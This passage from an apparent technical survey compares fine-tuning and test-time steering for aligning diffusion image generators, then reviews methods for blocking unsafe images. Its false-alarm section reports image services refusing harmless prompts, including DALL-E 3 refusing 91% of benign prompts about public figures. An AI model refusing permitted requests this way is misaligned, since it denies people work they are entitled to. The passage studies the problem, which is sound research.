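A comparison between methods is only matched for compute if it counts the scorer's compute too. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) notes that recent work mostly counts denoising steps and leaves the scorer out. Yet LLaVA-OneVision takes almost as long to check an image as the generator Infinity-2B takes to make one, about 0.8 seconds. In the paper, using a scorer that reads the generator's internal states cut the combined time for generating and checking by 63%.

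Best-of-N with the same time limit is the natural baseline because it is simple and hard to hack. In an experiment with up to 128 particles, DAS scored higher than best-of-N on both the target reward, PickScore, and HPS v2 for the same amount of computation. But DAS needed 23.9 GB of memory in the equal-time comparison by Zhai and colleagues, compared with 9.0 GB for MIRA and 2.6 GB for best-of-50.

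## Choosing between fine-tuning and test-time alignment, and combining them

Fine-tuning needs extra computation only once, while steering needs it for every image, so which takes less computation overall depends on how many images share one reward. Several newer methods combine the two, either by training a network to replace the search or by steering with an already fine-tuned model.

### The break-even point

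When Singhal and colleagues steered four particles on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image took 8.1 seconds, compared with 2.4 for ordinary sampling, so steering added 5.7 seconds per image. If fine-tuning the same model took an illustrative 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 seconds, it would use less GPU time than steering after about 63,000 images.

Real training times vary a lot. Xie, Guo and Gong (2026), in *HyperAlign*, list 12 GPU-hours for AlignProp, 192 for Diffusion-DPO and 216 for DanceGRPO. They also timed DyMO, a gradient-guidance method, at 162 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where ordinary sampling took 3. These figures give the following break-even points:

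| Fine-tuning method | GPU-hours | Images to break even with four steered particles | Images to break even with DyMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | 12 | 7,600 | 270 |
| Illustrative case | 100 | 63,000 | 2,300 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 192 | 121,000 | 4,300 |
| DanceGRPO | 216 | 136,000 | 4,900 |

These numbers are rough because the times come from different GPUs. They also hold only if both approaches produce equally good images and the first training run succeeds. A developer who tries five strengths of KL penalty at 100 GPU-hours each would have to generate about 316,000 images before fine-tuning used less computation than steering. But the calculation doesn't include waiting time. Someone using an interactive tool may not accept 8 seconds per image, even if steering uses less computation overall.

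Each time the reward changes, the model has to be fine-tuned again. At 10,000 images a day, steering needs 16 GPU-hours a day, so it takes a little over six days to use as much compute as 100 GPU-hours of training. Fine-tuning therefore saves about 10% of the compute if the reward changes weekly, but steering uses much less if it changes daily.

The case for steering is even stronger when rewards are personal. A person who makes 20 images a day would take more than eight years to reach 63,000 images. Training a separate model for each of the 631 people in *Personalize at Test Time* would take 63,100 GPU-hours. But if people's tastes are mostly different mixtures of a few basic rewards, a developer could train one set of LoRA weights per reward and blend them, as Clark and colleagues did.

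### HyperAlign

HyperAlign tries to keep the adaptability of steering without searching or computing gradients for each image. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights or inputs for another network. At each denoising step, the hypernetwork reads the noisy image x_t, the step number and the prompt c, and outputs a small set of LoRA weights:

Δθ_t = h(x_t, c, t)

The image model adds the LoRA weights to its frozen weights θ and takes an ordinary denoising step. A faster variant produces the LoRA weights once, at the start, and reuses them. Another updates them at only three points, which for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are 0%, 5% and 20% of the way through denoising.

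During training, the program scores the predicted clean image x̂_0 and backpropagates the reward into the hypernetwork. It also applies the ordinary denoising loss to images that people preferred. This loss is important because training with the HPS v2 reward alone led to clear reward hacking on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the HPS v2 score rose from 0.296 to 0.313 but CLIP similarity fell from 0.285 to 0.250.

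Xie and colleagues compared HyperAlign with steering and with recent reinforcement-learning methods, using 50 denoising steps and HPS v2 as the reward. MixGRPO is related to DanceGRPO but designed to train more efficiently.

| Model | Method | HPS v2 (target) | ImageReward | CLIP similarity | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No alignment | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.275 | 3 s |
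| | DyMO steering | 0.294 | 0.694 | 0.290 | 162 s |
| | DanceGRPO fine-tuning | 0.293 | 0.689 | 0.275 | 3 s |
| | HyperAlign, once per image | 0.288 | 0.595 | 0.287 | 3 s |
| | HyperAlign, every step | 0.296 | 0.773 | 0.285 | 5 s |
| FLUX.1-dev | No alignment | 0.307 | 1.023 | 0.265 | 15 s |
| | Best-of-20 | 0.311 | 1.124 | 0.267 | 300 s |
| | DyMO steering | 0.300 | 1.062 | 0.271 | 300 s |
| | DanceGRPO fine-tuning | 0.353 | 1.135 | 0.234 | 15 s |
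| | MixGRPO fine-tuning | 0.346 | 1.240 | 0.250 | 15 s |
| | HyperAlign, every step | 0.361 | 1.251 | 0.260 | 20 s |

On FLUX, the trained methods raised the target score far more than steering or best-of-20 and took much less time. They also lowered CLIP similarity, though HyperAlign lowered it the least. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DyMO nearly matched HyperAlign's target score and had the highest CLIP similarity, but took 32 times as long as HyperAlign.

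GenEval is a more independent check. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score was 0.39 without alignment, 0.41 with DanceGRPO, 0.50 with DyMO and 0.52 with HyperAlign. On FLUX, where Xie and colleagues added CLIP similarity to the reward, HyperAlign scored 0.70, DanceGRPO 0.68 and the original model 0.63. HyperAlign's position score fell from 0.21 to 0.20.

HyperAlign also kept more variety than the other trained methods. The average perceptual difference between FLUX images generated from the same prompt was 0.538 for the original model, 0.497 with HyperAlign, 0.466 with DanceGRPO and 0.390 with MixGRPO. In a study with 100 participants and 100 prompts, people chose HyperAlign's images most often for overall preference, visual appeal and match with the prompt.

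Some of the baselines may have been poorly set up. DAS scored −0.452 on ImageReward, well below the unmodified model, but Kim, Kim and Park had found that DAS raised the ImageReward score when they targeted PickScore.

Training HyperAlign took 8 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12 for FLUX. The every-step version adds 2 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its total time, including training, would match that of steering with four particles after about 7,800 images. Xie and colleagues report total times for 1,000 images, including training, of 8.83 hours for HyperAlign, 66 for FreeDoM and 83 for DyMO. However, their per-image times imply only 33 hours for FreeDoM and 45 for DyMO. The 8.83 hours corresponds to the once-per-image version of HyperAlign, and the better-scoring every-step version would take about 9.4. Even with these adjustments, HyperAlign takes much less time than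 the other two methods for 1,000 images.

### Noise hypernetworks

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a network f to do in one pass what ReNO does in 50 updates. It changes only the starting noise:

x_T′ = x_T + f(x_T, c)

A frozen one-step generator g then turns x_T′ into an image. The training loss is

½ · ‖f(x_T, c)‖² − r(g(x_T′))

where r is the same mixture of four rewards that ReNO uses. The first term approximates the KL divergence between the new noise and ordinary Gaussian noise. Passing noise through a fixed generator cannot increase this divergence, so limiting it also limits how far the distribution of images can move. If the divergence were exact, the ideal f would produce the reward-tilted distribution at α = 1.

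The approximation is good only if f responds very little to small changes in the noise. Suppose the noise is an array of 16,384 numbers, and any change in it alters f's output by at most a tenth as much. The error in the KL divergence could then be as large as 88. If the limit is a hundredth, the error is less than 1. These are worst cases, but they make the theoretical guarantee weaker than it first looks.

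The network f reuses the generator's own weights and adds trainable LoRA weights, so using it takes about one extra network pass. Eyring and colleagues trained it on about 70,000 prompts and tested it on GenEval prompts that were not among them:

| Generator | GenEval alone | With noise hypernetwork | With best-of-N | With ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
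| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, four steps | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | – | 0.76 (40 s) |

The hypernetwork achieved about half of ReNO's gain in roughly 1–2% of the time. For a fast generator, this speedup may determine whether the feature is usable.

Directly fine-tuning SANA-Sprint on the same rewards lowered its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67 with one step and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four. The noise hypernetwork raised the original scores to 0.75 and 0.77. However, the KL divergence that would restrain the fine-tuned model is intractable for one-step generators, so the hypernetwork's advantage may come more from having a workable penalty than from changing the noise.

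Noise hypernetworks are hard to train for ordinary diffusion models. When Xie and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, they had to backpropagate through the whole sampling process, which used too much memory and produced distorted images. They also adapted HyperAlign to one-step generators, and on one-step FLUX-schnell it reached an HPS score of 0.337, compared with 0.308 for the noise hypernetwork and 0.302 for the original model.

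### Whether hypernetworks count as test-time alignment

The survey by Liu and colleagues defines test-time alignment as alignment without fine-tuning the model. Noise hypernetworks meet this definition because the image generator's weights never change. Like Promptist, they learn from a reward in advance and then change only the generator's input.

HyperAlign does not really meet the definition of test-time alignment. It keeps the original weights frozen, but so does ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and both generate images using added weights that result from training. HyperAlign differs in choosing new added weights for each prompt and step, so "input-dependent fine-tuning" would be a better description.

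When budgeting, a developer can group both methods with fine-tuning, because they need a training run for each reward and neither evaluates the reward when generating an image. Users therefore cannot use a new reward without training, as they could with best-of-N or Feynman-Kac steering.

### Moving search results into the weights

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* uses test-time search to produce training data. Its method, DAV, repeats two stages:

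1. Search for high-reward trajectories with the current model. At each denoising step, draw several candidates, using the reward's gradient if it has one, and choose among them with weights based on r(x̂_0).
2. Fine-tune the model to make the steps of those trajectories more likely.

The improved model then makes the next search easier. In one variation, the search kept using the original model, and the aesthetic score did not rise. Repeating both stages therefore seems essential.

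DAV's second stage minimises KL(q* ‖ p_θ), where q* is the search's target distribution and p_θ is the model. This divergence becomes infinite if the model stops producing even one kind of image that q* contains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in effect minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(p_θ ‖ q*), which penalises lost variety only weakly. However, DAV can preserve only the variety that its search finds.

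A variant, DAV-KL, also penalises distance from the original model. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score as the reward:

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (held out) | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO fine-tuning | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT fine-tuning | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS steering | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
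| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV with search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL with search | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

DAV clearly beat the other fine-tuning methods on all three measures. It had a higher target score than DAS, but somewhat lower variety and held-out quality. After training, DAV needs only ordinary sampling, which took 3 seconds in Xie and colleagues' tests, compared with 25 for DAS. Searching with the trained model raised the target score further, but again added time per image.

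The training used only 40 simple animal prompts, so the results may not carry over to complicated requests. The search also makes training slow, which the paper gives as its main limitation. But DAV can learn from black-box rewards such as file size, and a developer can replace its search method with a faster one.

### A fine-tuned model as the steering signal

Singhal and colleagues used external rewards to steer fine-tuned models, but the fine-tuned model can also provide the steering signal itself. Run the original and tuned models on the same noisy image, and the difference between their predictions shows what fine-tuning changed. A sampler can then use

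v = (1 − w) · v_base + w · v_tuned

where v_base and v_tuned are the two models' predictions. Setting w = 0 gives the original model and w = 1 the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the alignment, and values above 1 exaggerate it. The formula is the same as for classifier-free guidance, with the two models in place of the predictions without and with the prompt.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, call this Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG). They connect w to the temperature α. If fine-tuning has reached the reward-tilted distribution, then

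p_base^(1−w) · p_tuned^w ∝ p_base · exp(w · r/α)

so mixing has the same effect as training with temperature α/w. In the earlier three-picture example, tuning at α = 1 makes 21% of the pictures striking. Applying the formula with w = 2 raises this to 52%, exactly as tuning at α = 0.5 would.

This equivalence holds for probabilities of finished images, but a sampler mixes predictions about noisy ones. In the earlier example of a half-finished image, continuation A ends with a reward of 0 or 2, and continuation B always ends with 1. A model tuned at α = 0.5 should give A a probability of 79%, but mixing with w = 2 from a model tuned at α = 1 gives A a probability of only 70%. The tuned model has learned soft values for α = 1, and doubling their effect does not produce the soft values for α = 0.5.

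Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which classifier-free guidance shares. They add that GRPO does not target the reward-tilted distribution. The sampled and predicted distributions matched closely in their one-dimensional test, but the image experiments are better evidence that the method is useful. SPO, in the table, is a step-by-step preference-training method.

| Model and fine-tuning | Measure | Original | Tuned | RLG |
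|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPO | ImageReward | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 (w = 2.4) |
| SDXL, SPO | ImageReward | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.14 (w = 1.4) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | PickScore | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.58 (w = 2.2) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | GenEval | 64.4% | 93.2% | 94.4% (w = 1.4) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | Accuracy of text in images | 54.3% | 88.6% | 93.0% (w = 2.8) |

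RLG's gains over plain fine-tuning are small, except on text accuracy and with the weakly aligned DPO model. RLG also needs predictions from two models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. With that much computation, a user could instead generate two images with the tuned model and keep the better one.

Adjusting the strength w after training is probably more valuable than exceeding the tuned model. Training for accurate text lowered the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 5.20, but setting w to 0.4 kept 71% of the gain in text accuracy with an aesthetic score of 5.28. Raising w to 2.8 lowered the aesthetic score to 5.00. Too large a w can also reduce the quantity the model was trained to increase. For a model trained to produce large files, the compression measure rose from 1.35 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3.

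*DeRaDiff* (2026), by Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, uses this kind of control to avoid training at many KL strengths. It mixes the probabilities of the next noisy image under the two models. Both are Gaussians with the same variance, so the mixture is another Gaussian, with mean

μ = (1 − w) · μ_base + w · μ_tuned

For a given sampler, the mean depends linearly on the model's prediction, so this is the same operation as RLG. Manujith and colleagues report that one tuned model closely approximates models trained from scratch at other strengths, on several measures of image quality and prompt alignment. The theorem covers w from 0 to 1. Moderately larger values also worked, but sampling became unstable as w increased further. In the example with five training runs, DeRaDiff would replace four and save 400 GPU-hours.

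*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* separates what people like from what they dislike. Jiang, Wen and Liu train one module on preferred images and another on rejected images, then add the difference between their predictions to the base model's:

v = v_base + w · (v_preferred − v_rejected)

Features that both modules have learned cancel out, much as they do with a negative prompt. The paper reports consistent improvements on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, using human choices from Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPDv3. Each step needs three predictions instead of one, so the method adds more computation than RLG does.

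### Transferring alignment from a small model to a large one

The difference between two predictions can also steer a third model. In *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, published in September 2026, Xie and colleagues fine-tune a small model and use its before-and-after pair to steer a larger one that has had no training on the reward. Their method, AlignGraft, uses

v = v_large + w · (v_small,tuned − v_small,base)

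Each step needs two extra forward passes of the small model but no reward evaluations or gradients, so the reward can be slow, private or a black box. The models must share a latent space and text encoders and add noise in the same way, as models from the same family often do.

The small pair in effect supplies a soft value for each noisy image, because fine-tuning raises the probability of noisy images that tend to lead to high-reward results, at every noise level. But this value reflects how the small model would finish the image, so the guidance may be wrong if the large model would finish it very differently. This problem remains even though Xie and colleagues prove that the formula combines the models exactly at a single noise level.

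The AlignGraft experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion). The FLUX test used two models of the same size, including FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO.

| Steered model | Measure | Source model, original | Source model, tuned | Steered model alone | With AlignGraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
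| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | HPS v2.1 | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| FLUX.1-Krea | HPS v2.1 | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.331 |

The transfer works surprisingly well. On GenEval, the large model's position score rose from 0.28 to 0.91, and its counting score from 0.67 to 0.84. However, the tuned small model had a higher overall GenEval score and takes much less computation to run. AlignGraft therefore makes sense when the large model offers something else, such as better detail. On HPS v2.1, the steered large model did beat the tuned small one, although the reward in that test was PickScore.

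Most scores peaked at moderate guidance strength and then fell, with preference and GenEval scores highest at w between about 2 and 4. With stronger guidance, the PickScore pair produced garish colours and the GenEval pair produced plain white backgrounds. Using a model pair instead of a reward model does not prevent reward hacking, because the pair has also learned the reward's weaknesses.

Xie and colleagues compare AlignGraft with the original and tuned models but not with reward-guided steering, so whether it outperforms best-of-N or Feynman-Kac steering is unknown. They call its overhead small, but if computation scales with parameter count, two passes through a 2.5-billion-parameter model add about 60% to the computation of one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model.

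For an image that normally takes 10 seconds, that adds about 6 seconds, roughly as much as four steered particles added on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If fine-tuning the large model took 100 GPU-hours more than fine-tuning the small one, fine-tuning the large model would use less total GPU time after about 58,000 images. AlignGraft is more attractive when several large models can share one small pair, or when a new version will soon replace the large model.

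## Preventing harmful images during generation

Researchers have used implicit guidance, explicit rewards and fine-tuning to stop diffusion models from making sexual or violent images, so this goal allows a fairly direct comparison of the three.

Blocking words in the prompt is not enough, because prompts that seem harmless can produce harmful images. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 4,703 real prompts from Lexica by searching for terms related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, yet two image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. The prompt set, called I2P (inappropriate image prompts), became a standard test. Toxic prompts can also produce safe images. In *Comprehensive Evaluation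 and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 500 highly toxic prompts from 4chan, and human annotators found only 23% of the resulting images unsafe.

### Guiding away from a description of unsafe content

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third noise prediction to classifier-free guidance, made with a text u that lists unsafe content, such as "violence" and "nudity":

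ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅) − m · (ε_θ(x_t, u) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))]

The weight m varies across the image. It is zero wherever ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, u) exceeds a threshold. Elsewhere, it is the size of this difference multiplied by a large constant, up to a maximum of 1. (The published formula has a minimum of 1, but the explanation beside it describes a maximum.)

In the earlier one-pixel example, the network predicts noise of 0.45 with the prompt and 0.60 without it, so guidance at s = 3 gives 0.15. Suppose it predicts 0.50 with the unsafe text. The prompt's prediction minus the unsafe text's is −0.05, which is below the medium setting's threshold of 0.01, so m is 1. The guided noise becomes 0.60 + 3 × (−0.15 + 0.10) = 0.45. The safety term has cancelled two-thirds of the prompt's effect on this pixel.

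SLD's medium setting starts guidance after the first 10 steps to preserve the image's composition. The maximum setting applies guidance from the first step and raises the threshold to 1, so m is 1 almost everywhere and the effect resembles that of an ordinary negative prompt.

| Setting | Flagged images on I2P | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% | 14.4 |
| Negative prompt | 18% | – |
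| SLD, weak | 29% | 15.8 |
| SLD, medium | 19% | 16.9 |
| SLD, strong | 13% | 18.3 |
| SLD, maximum | 9% | 18.8 |

Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of harmless images, so most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting may be harmless. If the classifiers also flag every harmful image, about 33% of images are harmful without guidance and about 4% at the strong setting.

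The higher FID suggests some loss of quality. In a user study, people rated SLD's images as equal or better in quality about 63% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for SLD, but the figure includes ties.

SLD also reduces unsafe images from harmless prompts. For prompts consisting of a country and the word "body", 35% of Stable Diffusion's images contained nudity on average, and more than 75% did for Japan. SLD's strong setting lowered the average to 9% and the rate for Japan to 12%.

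### Filtering the prompt's embedding

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, change the prompt's embedding instead. Their method places the embeddings of several unsafe phrases side by side in a matrix U. The matrix

P = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

then projects any vector onto the space these phrases span. SAFREE uses it as follows:

1. For each word i, average the embeddings of all the other words in the prompt. Call the result p_i.
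2. Compute d_i = ‖(I − P) · p_i‖, the distance from this average to the unsafe space, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Flag the word if d_i is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other words. A large distance means that the prompt moves away from the unsafe space when the word is gone.
4. Replace a flagged word's embedding e with P_in(I − P)e, where P_in projects onto the space spanned by the averages p_i.

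For example, if the unsafe direction lies along the first of two coordinates, I − P turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The second projection keeps the embedding close to ones the model can interpret, but it can restore a little of the unsafe component.

SAFREE uses the filtered embedding for only some denoising steps, and uses it for more steps when filtering has changed the prompt a lot. The published formula gives five steps for a negligible change and only seven when the original and filtered embeddings are at right angles. Inside the network, SAFREE also weakens some of the coarse features that the filtered prompt has strengthened.

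In Yoon and colleagues' nudity test on I2P, SAFREE cut the failure rate from 17.8% to 3.4%, while SLD's maximum setting cut it to 11.5%. On ordinary COCO captions, SAFREE lowered the CLIP score only from 31.3 to 31.1, while SLD's maximum setting lowered it to 28.5. Both methods took about 9.8 seconds per image.

Flagging the right words seems to matter more than how SAFREE replaces them. On two harder sets of prompts, replacing the flagged words with an empty embedding gave failure rates of 43% and 51%. Using the projection alone gave 42% and 60%, with slightly better image quality.

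### Scoring the predicted image for safety

SLD and SAFREE never check whether the image being generated is unsafe. An explicit method can check by running a safety classifier on the predicted clean image x̂_0. The ideal reward would be the log of the probability that the image is safe, with α = 1, as for any other class of images. Even if 39% of the original model's images were unsafe, excluding them all would give a KL divergence from that model of only log(1/0.61), or 0.49.

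*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang et al., 2025) compares two ways of using a safety score g. Safe Data Guidance (SDG) adjusts the trajectory by following the gradient of log g(x̂_0) with respect to x_t, as Universal Guidance does. Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) updates the prompt's embedding during generation, as DATE does, but without fixing the size of each update.

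For nudity, g is minus the total confidence of the NudeNet detector. For violence, it is minus the CLIP similarity between the image and a description of violence. STG can skip the update when x̂_0 already looks safe.

These scores can rank images by safety, but they are not probabilities. Na and colleagues tested a two-dimensional example using a score that had the right order but the wrong shape. SDG's samples ended up further from the correct distribution than STG's. They attribute this to STG working through the model's response to text, which keeps the result closer to images the model would normally make.

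On COCO captions, which are mostly harmless, the methods for removing nudity had these effects:

| Method | Type | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No safeguard | 23.2 | 32.0 |
| SLD | Implicit | 24.3 | 31.3 |
| SAFREE | Implicit | 28.4 | 30.3 |
| SDG | Explicit | 26.9 | 30.0 |
| STG | Explicit | 22.0 | 31.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 22.9 | 30.0 |
| DUO | Fine-tuning | 23.3 | 31.9 |

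STG had the best FID, but its images matched the captions slightly less well than SLD's. SDG uses a safety score but did worse than SLD on both measures, so using a safety score does not by itself preserve image quality.

On a set of prompts meant to test safeguards against nudity, STG raised the share of safe images from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on its settings. SLD reached 76% and SAFREE 36%. But the comparison favours STG, because STG used NudeNet for guidance and the evaluation used it to classify the images.

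The violence results are better evidence because the images were judged by a different model (GPT-4o) from the one used for steering (CLIP). At the strongest setting tested, STG raised the share of safe images from 11% to 70% on FLUX, from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. Between 23% and 32% of images were still unsafe.

Like other gradient methods, STG needs far more memory than implicit guidance. STG took 24 to 51 seconds and used 45 GB to generate a batch of four images, while SLD took 23 seconds and used 13.5 GB. Half-precision arithmetic cut STG's memory use to 23 GB with little effect on safety.

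*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) applies a safety classifier to flow models that generate images in only a few steps. The guidance is strongest early in generation and fades toward the end. In the paper's examples, images for safe prompts stay nearly unchanged even when the guidance is strong.

### Steering away from example images

A set of unsafe pictures can take the place of a safety score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that x̂_0 averages over safe and unsafe endings. Removing the unsafe part gives

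x̂_safe = x̂_0 + β · (x̂_0 − x̂_unsafe)

where β is the probability that x_t leads to an unsafe image, divided by the probability that it leads to a safe one. Suppose a pixel averages 0.5 over the safe endings and −0.5 over the unsafe ones, and 20% of endings are unsafe. Then x̂_0 is 0.3 and β is 0.25, and the formula correctly gives 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The method estimates x̂_unsafe as an average of the example images, weighted by how well each explains x_t, as LiDAR does with its drafts. The true β is intractable, so Kim and colleagues use a rough substitute with a hand-tuned strength. They apply the correction only early in generation. The method only loosely fits the definition of explicit guidance because it scores no images, but its information about what is unsafe comes from outside the model.

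Kim and colleagues used images from I2P as their examples, so they tested the safe denoiser on CoPro, another prompt set with the same categories. It reduced the average probability of an inappropriate image from 0.223 to 0.187, a smaller improvement than with SLD (0.170) or SAFREE (0.153). Adding the safe denoiser to SAFREE lowered the figure to 0.144, although the scores for illegal activity and shocking images got slightly worse. The CLIP score fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points in each case. With 3,000 example images, the safe denoiser added only 0.07 seconds per image to SAFREE.

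### Comparison with removing a concept by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model less able to draw a concept. ESD, for example, trains the network to steer its predictions away from the concept, while UCE calculates new attention weights directly. Yoon et al. and Chen et al. each compared such methods with test-time guidance on I2P, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of unsafe images.

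| Method | Changes the weights? | Nudity (Yoon and colleagues) | Nudity, violence and horror (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | No | – | 74% |
| SLD, medium | No | 20% | 60% |
| SLD, maximum | No | 35% | 92% |
| SAFREE | No | 81% | – |
| ESD | Yes | 21% | 6–10% |
| UCE | Yes | 42% | 23% |
| MACE | Yes | 87% | 33% |
| AU | Yes | – | 71% |

The two studies disagree about which approach works better. MACE beat SLD easily in the first and lost badly in the second. One likely reason is that the studies covered different ranges of content. The fine-tuned methods did worst on horror, which often depends on mood and symbolism, whereas nudity is a fairly concrete target. Chen and colleagues also kept the settings recommended in the original papers, which may not suit such a broad target. The low figures for SLD in the first study are harder to explain, because Schramowski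 and colleagues measured an 83% reduction in flagged images for I2P's sexual prompts at the maximum setting.

Strong removal lowers image quality with either approach. In Chen and colleagues' tests on COCO captions, going from SLD's medium setting to its maximum raised FID from 24.0 to 33.4. MACE had the worst FID, 51.2, and an ImageReward score of −1.88, compared with −0.31 for SLD's maximum setting. ESD had the best FID, 17.8, but removed very little.

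Milder guidance can also fail to remove many unsafe images when prompts are difficult. On 501 red-teaming prompts, SLD's medium setting removed only 32% of unsafe images, compared with 96% for its maximum setting, 94% for AU and 85% for MACE.

Fine-tuning a model to prevent harmful images often takes little computation. ESD took about 4,500 seconds to train and then 6.8 seconds per image, while SAFREE took 9.9 seconds per image without training. ESD therefore uses less total time after about 1,500 images. UCE's edit takes about a second, so UCE uses less total time than SAFREE after the first image.

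As *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out, a safeguard in the sampling code protects only where the operator keeps it running.

Combining the two approaches does not always help, as *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports. This makes sense for SLD, which uses the model's own knowledge of unsafe content to steer away from it. But Schramowski and colleagues got their best results with SLD on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. The text encoder's training data had not gone through that filter, which may be why the guidance still worked. STG, which gets its signal from an outside scorer, improved on the fine-tuned model DUO in tests on violence.

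### False alarms on harmless prompts

Safety measures can also block or change harmless pictures. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the game Minecraft. They tested 1,800 of these, along with 1,785 harmful prompts, on five image-generation services and models. The systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 91% of harmless prompts about public figures and organisations' privacy.

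Cheng and colleagues left out guidance and fine-tuning. When these methods cause a false alarm, they usually still return a picture, but it may lack something the user legitimately asked for. The COCO results give some idea of this problem, but few COCO captions resemble a request for a medical illustration or a battle scene, where mistakes are more likely.

Chen and colleagues measured one kind of over-removal by comparing how often each method removed exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks with how often it removed other bare body parts, such as feet and bellies. With SLD, the removal rate for the intended parts was 12 percentage points higher at the medium setting but only 4 points higher at the maximum setting. SalUn, a fine-tuning method trained on unsafe images, removed the harmless parts more often than the intended ones.

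*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tries to reduce both misses and false alarms. At each denoising step, it estimates how much the safety correction overlaps with the harmless part of the prompt, then strengthens, adjusts or drops its own extra correction. On three red-teaming sets, it reduced SAFREE's failure rates from 28–60% to 3–17%. On COCO captions, FID improved from 25.3 to 21.0, but the CLIP score fell from 31.0 to 30.4, so the images matched harmless captions slightly less well.
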